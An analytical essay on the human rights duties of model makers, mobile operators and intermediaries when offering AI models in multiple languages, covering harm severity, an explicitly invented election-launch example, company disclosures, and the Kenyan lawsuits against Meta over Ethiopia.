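A company's obligations over a harm depend on how it is involved. A company causes a harm when its own action is enough to produce it. For example, a firm that runs a phone assistant causes harm if it accidentally publishes callers' numbers with their questions about HIV. The firm should stop publishing them and provide a remedy, such as compensation.

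A company contributes to harm when its actions combine with those of others to cause it, or when it makes it easier or more tempting for others to do harm. Suppose a model maker knows that its assistant makes up voting rules when answering in Tamil, and keeps promoting it to Tamil speakers without a warning. If people then miss the registration deadline, the company has probably contributed, even if an out-of-date government website did too. It should end its own part in the harm, press the others to end theirs, and help provide a remedy.

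If a business partner causes harm through a shared product or service and the company did nothing to bring it about, the company is only linked to the harm. An operator would be in this position if the model maker secretly misused customers' conversations. The operator should then use its leverage to change the model maker's behaviour. If that fails, it should consider ending the partnership, but the principles don't require it to pay for the remedy.

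Operators might prefer to be classed as merely linked to an assistant's wrong answers. That position is reasonable for an operator that gives a free subscription to people who already buy data. It is much weaker for an operator that makes one assistant free to use but charges full price for the data needed to reach any source that could contradict it, because people are then less likely to check an answer.

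A company's responsibility for a harm can also change with what it knows. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company linked to a harm can become a contributor to it if the company takes no reasonable steps to prevent it. Similarly, an operator that ignores hundreds of complaints about wrong answers in Ndebele could become a contributor to the harm those answers cause.

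### Which harms come first

A company that can't deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe. The UN human rights office's guide to the principles explains severity in terms of scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can undo it. A harm can be severe on one of these measures alone, so a small chance of a death can deserve attention before minor mistakes that are almost certain.

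A wrong date in an answer about basketball history could reach 10,000 pupils and do little harm, because a teacher can correct it, while wrong advice on a snakebite might reach one person and kill them. The harm from a false rule about voter registration depends on timing. An official can correct it on the radio a month before the deadline, but once the deadline has passed, the people who relied on the rule can't vote.

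Companies should take more care where there is armed conflict or a serious risk of it. A 2020 report by the UN's expert group on business and human rights called this "heightened" due diligence. Ordinary due diligence means studying how a product could harm people. Under heightened due diligence, a company should also study the conflict itself, including who the armed groups are, what could set off violence, and how its product might help one side. Companies should start when warning signs appear, such as a rise in hate speech, rather than wait for a war to begin.

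### Dividing the work

An assistant's users may depend on three companies that can each do things the others can't.

| Company | What it controls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training, safeguards, updates and usually the conversations | Test each language; publish the results; correct errors |
| Operator | Price, promotion, short numbers and local staff | Choose a suitable assistant; make other sources affordable; keep a reporting channel open |
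| Intermediary | Contracts, and sometimes the choice of model, instructions and filters | Pass on test results and complaints; write these duties into contracts |

When people use an assistant through an operator's own app, the operator may control the assistant's instructions and store users' questions, so it also takes on some of the model maker's duties.

Small operators have the most leverage over Google or OpenAI before they sign, when they can still refuse, and little once an offer has started. An intermediary such as Cassava, which negotiates for many operators, could demand the assistant's scores in each language or a named person to call in a crisis. If nobody writes these duties into the contract, each company can plausibly assume that another is handling them.

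### An invented example

Suppose an operator wants to waive data charges for an assistant for six months in a country with three main languages and an election six months away. The country, the companies and all the figures are invented. The official language has plenty of text online, the northern language has a few newspapers, and the southern language has almost nothing. The operator expects a million users in the official language, 500,000 in the northern language and 200,000 in the southern one.

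Before launch, native speakers write 100 questions in each language about voting, health and local services. Two of them then mark each of the assistant's answers, which takes 50 hours at five minutes per marking. They judge 94% of the answers correct in the official language, 88% in the northern language and 61% in the southern one. With 100 questions per language, the gap between 94% and 88% could be chance, but the southern result is clearly worse.

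If one user in ten asks a question about voting and these error rates apply, the assistant will give about 7,800 wrong answers in the southern language and 6,000 in the official one, which has five times as many users. An average score for the whole country would not show how much worse the assistant does in the southern language.

The operator should warn southern speakers that the assistant often gets voting rules wrong in their language. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to help. The warning should be in the speakers' own language, appear where they type or speak their questions, and give the election commission's phone number.

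Where data-pricing rules allow it, the operator should also make the commission's website and several news sites free to use. It should publish how it chose the news sites, since a government that controls its licence may want only friendly ones included. Alternatively, it can give every user a small allowance of ordinary data and let them choose which sites to visit. Neither option would help speakers of the southern language much, so the operator could pay a local radio station to record the voting rules and let people listen to them on a free phone number.

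Under the principles, people should have an accessible way to complain and know what will happen next. A reporting channel could let customers send a free text or voice message in any of the three languages and get a reply within two days. If 1.7 million users ask three questions a week and report one answer in a thousand, about 5,100 reports will arrive each week. Reading them at three minutes each would take 255 hours, enough work for six to seven full-time reviewers.

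People report only the mistakes they notice, so the operator should also pay local groups to ask the assistant test questions every week. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching guide, lists identifying, preventing and remedying harm among the steps of due diligence. If testers find the assistant giving a false voting rule, the model maker could send a correction to everyone who received it, but it would need a way to do this without revealing to anyone else what those people had asked.

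**A plan for unrest.** Before the campaign, the companies should decide who can change the assistant's behaviour at night or on a weekend, and who will be available then to read the southern language. They should test how the assistant answers questions that assume an attack has happened. When it has no reliable reports, it should say so and give practical advice, such as a number for the Red Cross. The operator also needs a policy for government orders. It should check that each order is legal, do no more than the order requires, and tell customers about it unless the law forbids this.

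If the free offer starts now, it will end in the week of the election. Customers who have got used to asking the assistant would lose it just when they want to know whether the polling stations are safe. The operator should extend the offer past the vote and the announcement of results. It should warn people by text, in their own language, several weeks before the offer ends, and make sure no charge starts automatically.

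Given these test results, the operator could reasonably launch the assistant in the official and northern languages and have it answer voting questions from text the election commission has checked. Promoting it in the southern language before the vote would be hard to justify.

### What the companies publish

The companies have publicly committed to parts of this list. The election measures in the table are mostly from 2024, and the companies may have changed them since.

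| Company or body | Languages | Elections | Human rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Lists supported languages; no safety scores for each | Has limited Gemini's election answers | Commits to the UN principles; no public assessment of the Cassava offer |
| OpenAI | Exam scores in some languages | Sent American voters to an official information site | No public assessment of ChatGPT's operator deals |
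| Meta | Lists languages for Meta AI | Blocked some questions in India and linked to the Election Commission | Yearly reports; assessments of Facebook in several countries |
| Anthropic | Exam scores in 14 languages besides English; one combined safety score for seven | Sent American voters to a voting information site | No public assessment for a single country |
| GSMA | Joint project to build African language models | No specific rules for assistants | A guide for operators to assess their own use of AI |

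Meta has the longest record of human rights assessment, partly because of Myanmar. But the company commissioned BSR's assessment of Myanmar after the violence of 2017, years after Facebook had become the country's main source of news. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should begin assessing a new product or partnership as early as possible, when they can still change the plan.

Companies' election measures work better where officials provide good information. Sending an American to an official voting site works because the site is current and the person can afford to open it. In Sri Lanka, the election commission's own list of candidates was out of date, so a link to it would not have helped. A company would have to check the official source first, and sometimes help update it, to serve voters there equally well.

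The GSMA acknowledges many of the risks, including that a lack of transparency can undermine confidence and that AI without safeguards could help spread scams. It has started a research project on these risks and invited operators to contribute. But the project's main aim is to get more people to use the internet, and the GSMA has not set minimum conditions that operators should meet before giving away an assistant.

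None of these bodies appears to publish a minimum level of performance for offering an assistant in a language. An operator can therefore learn from Anthropic's Yoruba scores how the model performs on an exam, but not whether Anthropic considers that performance good enough for health advice.

### The Kenyan lawsuits over Ethiopia

Courts could make some of these voluntary responsibilities legally binding. The closest test is a Kenyan case about Facebook's role in the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. In late 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, of links to the Tigrayan rebels. Three weeks after the first of these posts, men followed him home and shot him dead, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

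His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom Facebook posts had falsely accused of working for the rebels, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. According to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, the petitioners want the court to make Meta stop promoting viral hate and employ enough moderators in the relevant languages. TBIJ's *£2bn Meta court case over Ethiopian hate speech clears legal hurdle* (2025) reported that they also want two funds totalling £1.8 billion.

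Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in California courts. Its contractor in Nairobi had stopped moderating posts in March 2023, after the petitioners sued.

On 3 April 2025, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, a judge of the High Court of Kenya found that decisions by moderators in Kenya may have affected people's rights in other countries, and that this falls within the court's jurisdiction. The judge also ruled that at least three judges should hear the case because it raises unsettled questions of public importance, including how far platforms are accountable when their AI leads to violations of rights and whether that AI discriminates between regions of the world.

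The ruling did not decide whether Facebook's software or moderation contributed to the professor's death. Amnesty International had cited the UN principles in its arguments, but the judge relied on Kenya's constitution instead, so the case has not yet tested the principles' legal weight.

Meta has since taken the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, and Foxglove was still awaiting a result around July 2026. Gathimba reported that the High Court would hear arguments on 12 November about whether the petitioners could add new evidence. Neither court appears to have announced a decision. Almost four years after the petitioners sued, no court has heard their main claims. Gathimba writes that the truce in Tigray has collapsed.

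Two related cases concern the moderators themselves, one brought by Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, and the other by 183 of his colleagues. Meta argued that its contractor, Sama, had employed them. Nothias notes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a Kenyan judge nevertheless called Meta their "true employer", partly because they worked with Facebook's own software. The Court of Appeal let both cases continue in September 2024, but AllAfrica's *Kenya* reports further postponements. If the judge's view survives a full trial, an AI company may find it hard to leave all responsibility for Swahili reviewers with a contractor.

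### What these cases could mean for an assistant

The country where such a case is heard may decide its outcome. In April 2026 a US appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees because American law protects Meta from claims over what people post on Facebook, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). If Meta had moved the Ethiopian case to California, it could have used the same defence. An AI company would probably find that defence harder to use, because its own model writes the answers.

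The High Court emphasised that moderators had worked in Nairobi, so its reasoning might reward neglect by making a company that employs no reviewers in Kenya harder to sue there than one that does. However, in Motaung's case the employment court also considered the advertising that Meta sells in Kenya and the products it offers there. An AI company that earns subscription fees through a Kenyan operator could have similar ties to the country.

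The operator would be the easiest company to sue, since it has a licence, offices and money in the country. This gives it a practical reason to insist on language tests, whatever it thinks of the UN principles.

Proving that an assistant led to a death would be harder than proving that a Facebook post did, because the assistant's answers are private. A company that wants to be accountable should therefore keep records for serious complaints and let independent investigators see them, while protecting users' privacy.

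### Whether dependence makes the duty stronger

One view is that a mistake is worse when the user can't easily check it, so the company should work harder to prevent it. A person in a Zambian village with an empty data balance may have to act on a wrong answer about voting, while someone in London can open another website for almost nothing. The principles support this view to some extent, because under them, companies should give special attention to groups at greater risk of harm.

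The argument for an obligation is stronger when the company helped create users' dependence on the assistant. An operator that makes one assistant free changes which sources people use and gains customers by doing so. It therefore bears some responsibility when those people lack other sources.

What a company knew also affects what it owes its users. Nearly a year before the Tigray war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for reports from Ethiopian civil society. In December 2021 Meta's Oversight Board noted that Ethiopians relied on Facebook for news of the war because local media hardly covered the affected areas. The Board's statement came a month after the professor's death, but Kaye's warning came early enough for the companies to act on it.

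There is a serious case against a stronger duty. It would place heavy obligations on a company that offers a useful but imperfect assistant in Chad and none on a company that offers nothing there, which could persuade companies to stay in rich markets. It would also hold companies responsible for poor schools, censorship and expensive data, which are mainly the fault of governments. And a separate standard for poor people can be condescending, since many are used to doubting what they hear from officials and salesmen.

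The objection is more pressing for small languages because the cost of review is spread over fewer users. If a part-time reviewer costs $6,000 a year, that is three cents per user for a language with 200,000 users, but $3 per user for one with 2,000, which might be more than the company would ever earn from them.

The best view is that companies have the same duty everywhere, but meeting it takes more work where mistakes do more harm. Similarly, engineers must make every bridge safe, which takes more steel in an earthquake zone. Under this view, companies are responsible for launching a product that is unsafe in a country's conditions, though not for the country's poverty. For very small languages, companies could share the cost of tests and reviewers, as the GSMA's partners plan to share the work of building models.

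### Whether to withhold a flawed assistant

The strongest argument for offering a flawed assistant is that people can do worse without it. Suppose 1,000 parents each have a child with diarrhoea, and 600 already know to give fluids with salt and sugar. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time advises all 1,000, and they all follow its advice, 900 children get the right treatment. Withholding the assistant would leave 300 more children without that treatment, and nobody would blame the company, because harm from a missing product doesn't appear in any record.

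The evidence of benefit from the school trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone strengthens the case for offering the assistant in languages it handles poorly. People in rich countries got ChatGPT when it made many more mistakes, and were free to decide for themselves whether to use it. Speakers of Bemba could fairly ask why a company in California should make that decision for them. Withholding a language can also keep the assistant bad at it, since the company receives no questions or corrections from its speakers.

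The total of 900 doesn't show that the assistant left some parents worse off. Of the 600 who already knew the treatment, 60 got wrong advice and followed it, while 360 of the other 400 learned the right treatment. Under the UN principles, a company can't offset harm to some people by helping others. Taken literally, this could rule out almost any medical product, because most medicines harm somebody. Drug regulators accept such harm if companies have tested the medicine, warned people about the risk and reduced it where they can. The same conditions are reasonable for an assistant, and a company that launches one without tests or warnings doesn't meet them.

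The case for withholding the assistant is strongest during a conflict. A parent who asks it for medical advice has at least chosen to use it, but if it confirms a false rumour about an attack, the people killed may be neighbours who never used it, and the companies can't reverse those deaths with an update. Harm is also possible where language is not the problem. In Kenya, weaker business owners lost money with an assistant that worked in the country's main business language.

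These arguments are partly about different subjects, so a compromise is possible. A company can answer questions about fractions and goats while limiting what it says about elections and fighting. It can also start with a few thousand users in each language, review their conversations with their permission, and expand only if the results are good. Viamo started similarly in Zambia, with 500 callers, but it has not published a test of accuracy.

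Releasing an assistant one language at a time is the most obvious compromise, but it is hard to enforce because people can type in any language. In the invented example, the operator can only leave the southern speakers' language out of its menus and advertising, and have the assistant reply that it can't yet answer reliably in that language. Some people will ignore this and ask anyway.

The other weakness is political. Where each language belongs to an ethnic group, launching in two of three languages during an election campaign gives only two groups a free service. Politicians could call this favouritism, and the excluded group would have some reason to agree. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing one passing score for all languages before testing, and by immediately giving southern speakers something of similar value, such as free calls to recorded health and voting information.

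Staged release also needs a deadline. If the southern language is still "coming soon" two years later, the company has effectively decided to exclude it. If the company committed to repeating the test every three months and publishing the score, southern speakers could see whether anyone was working on their language.
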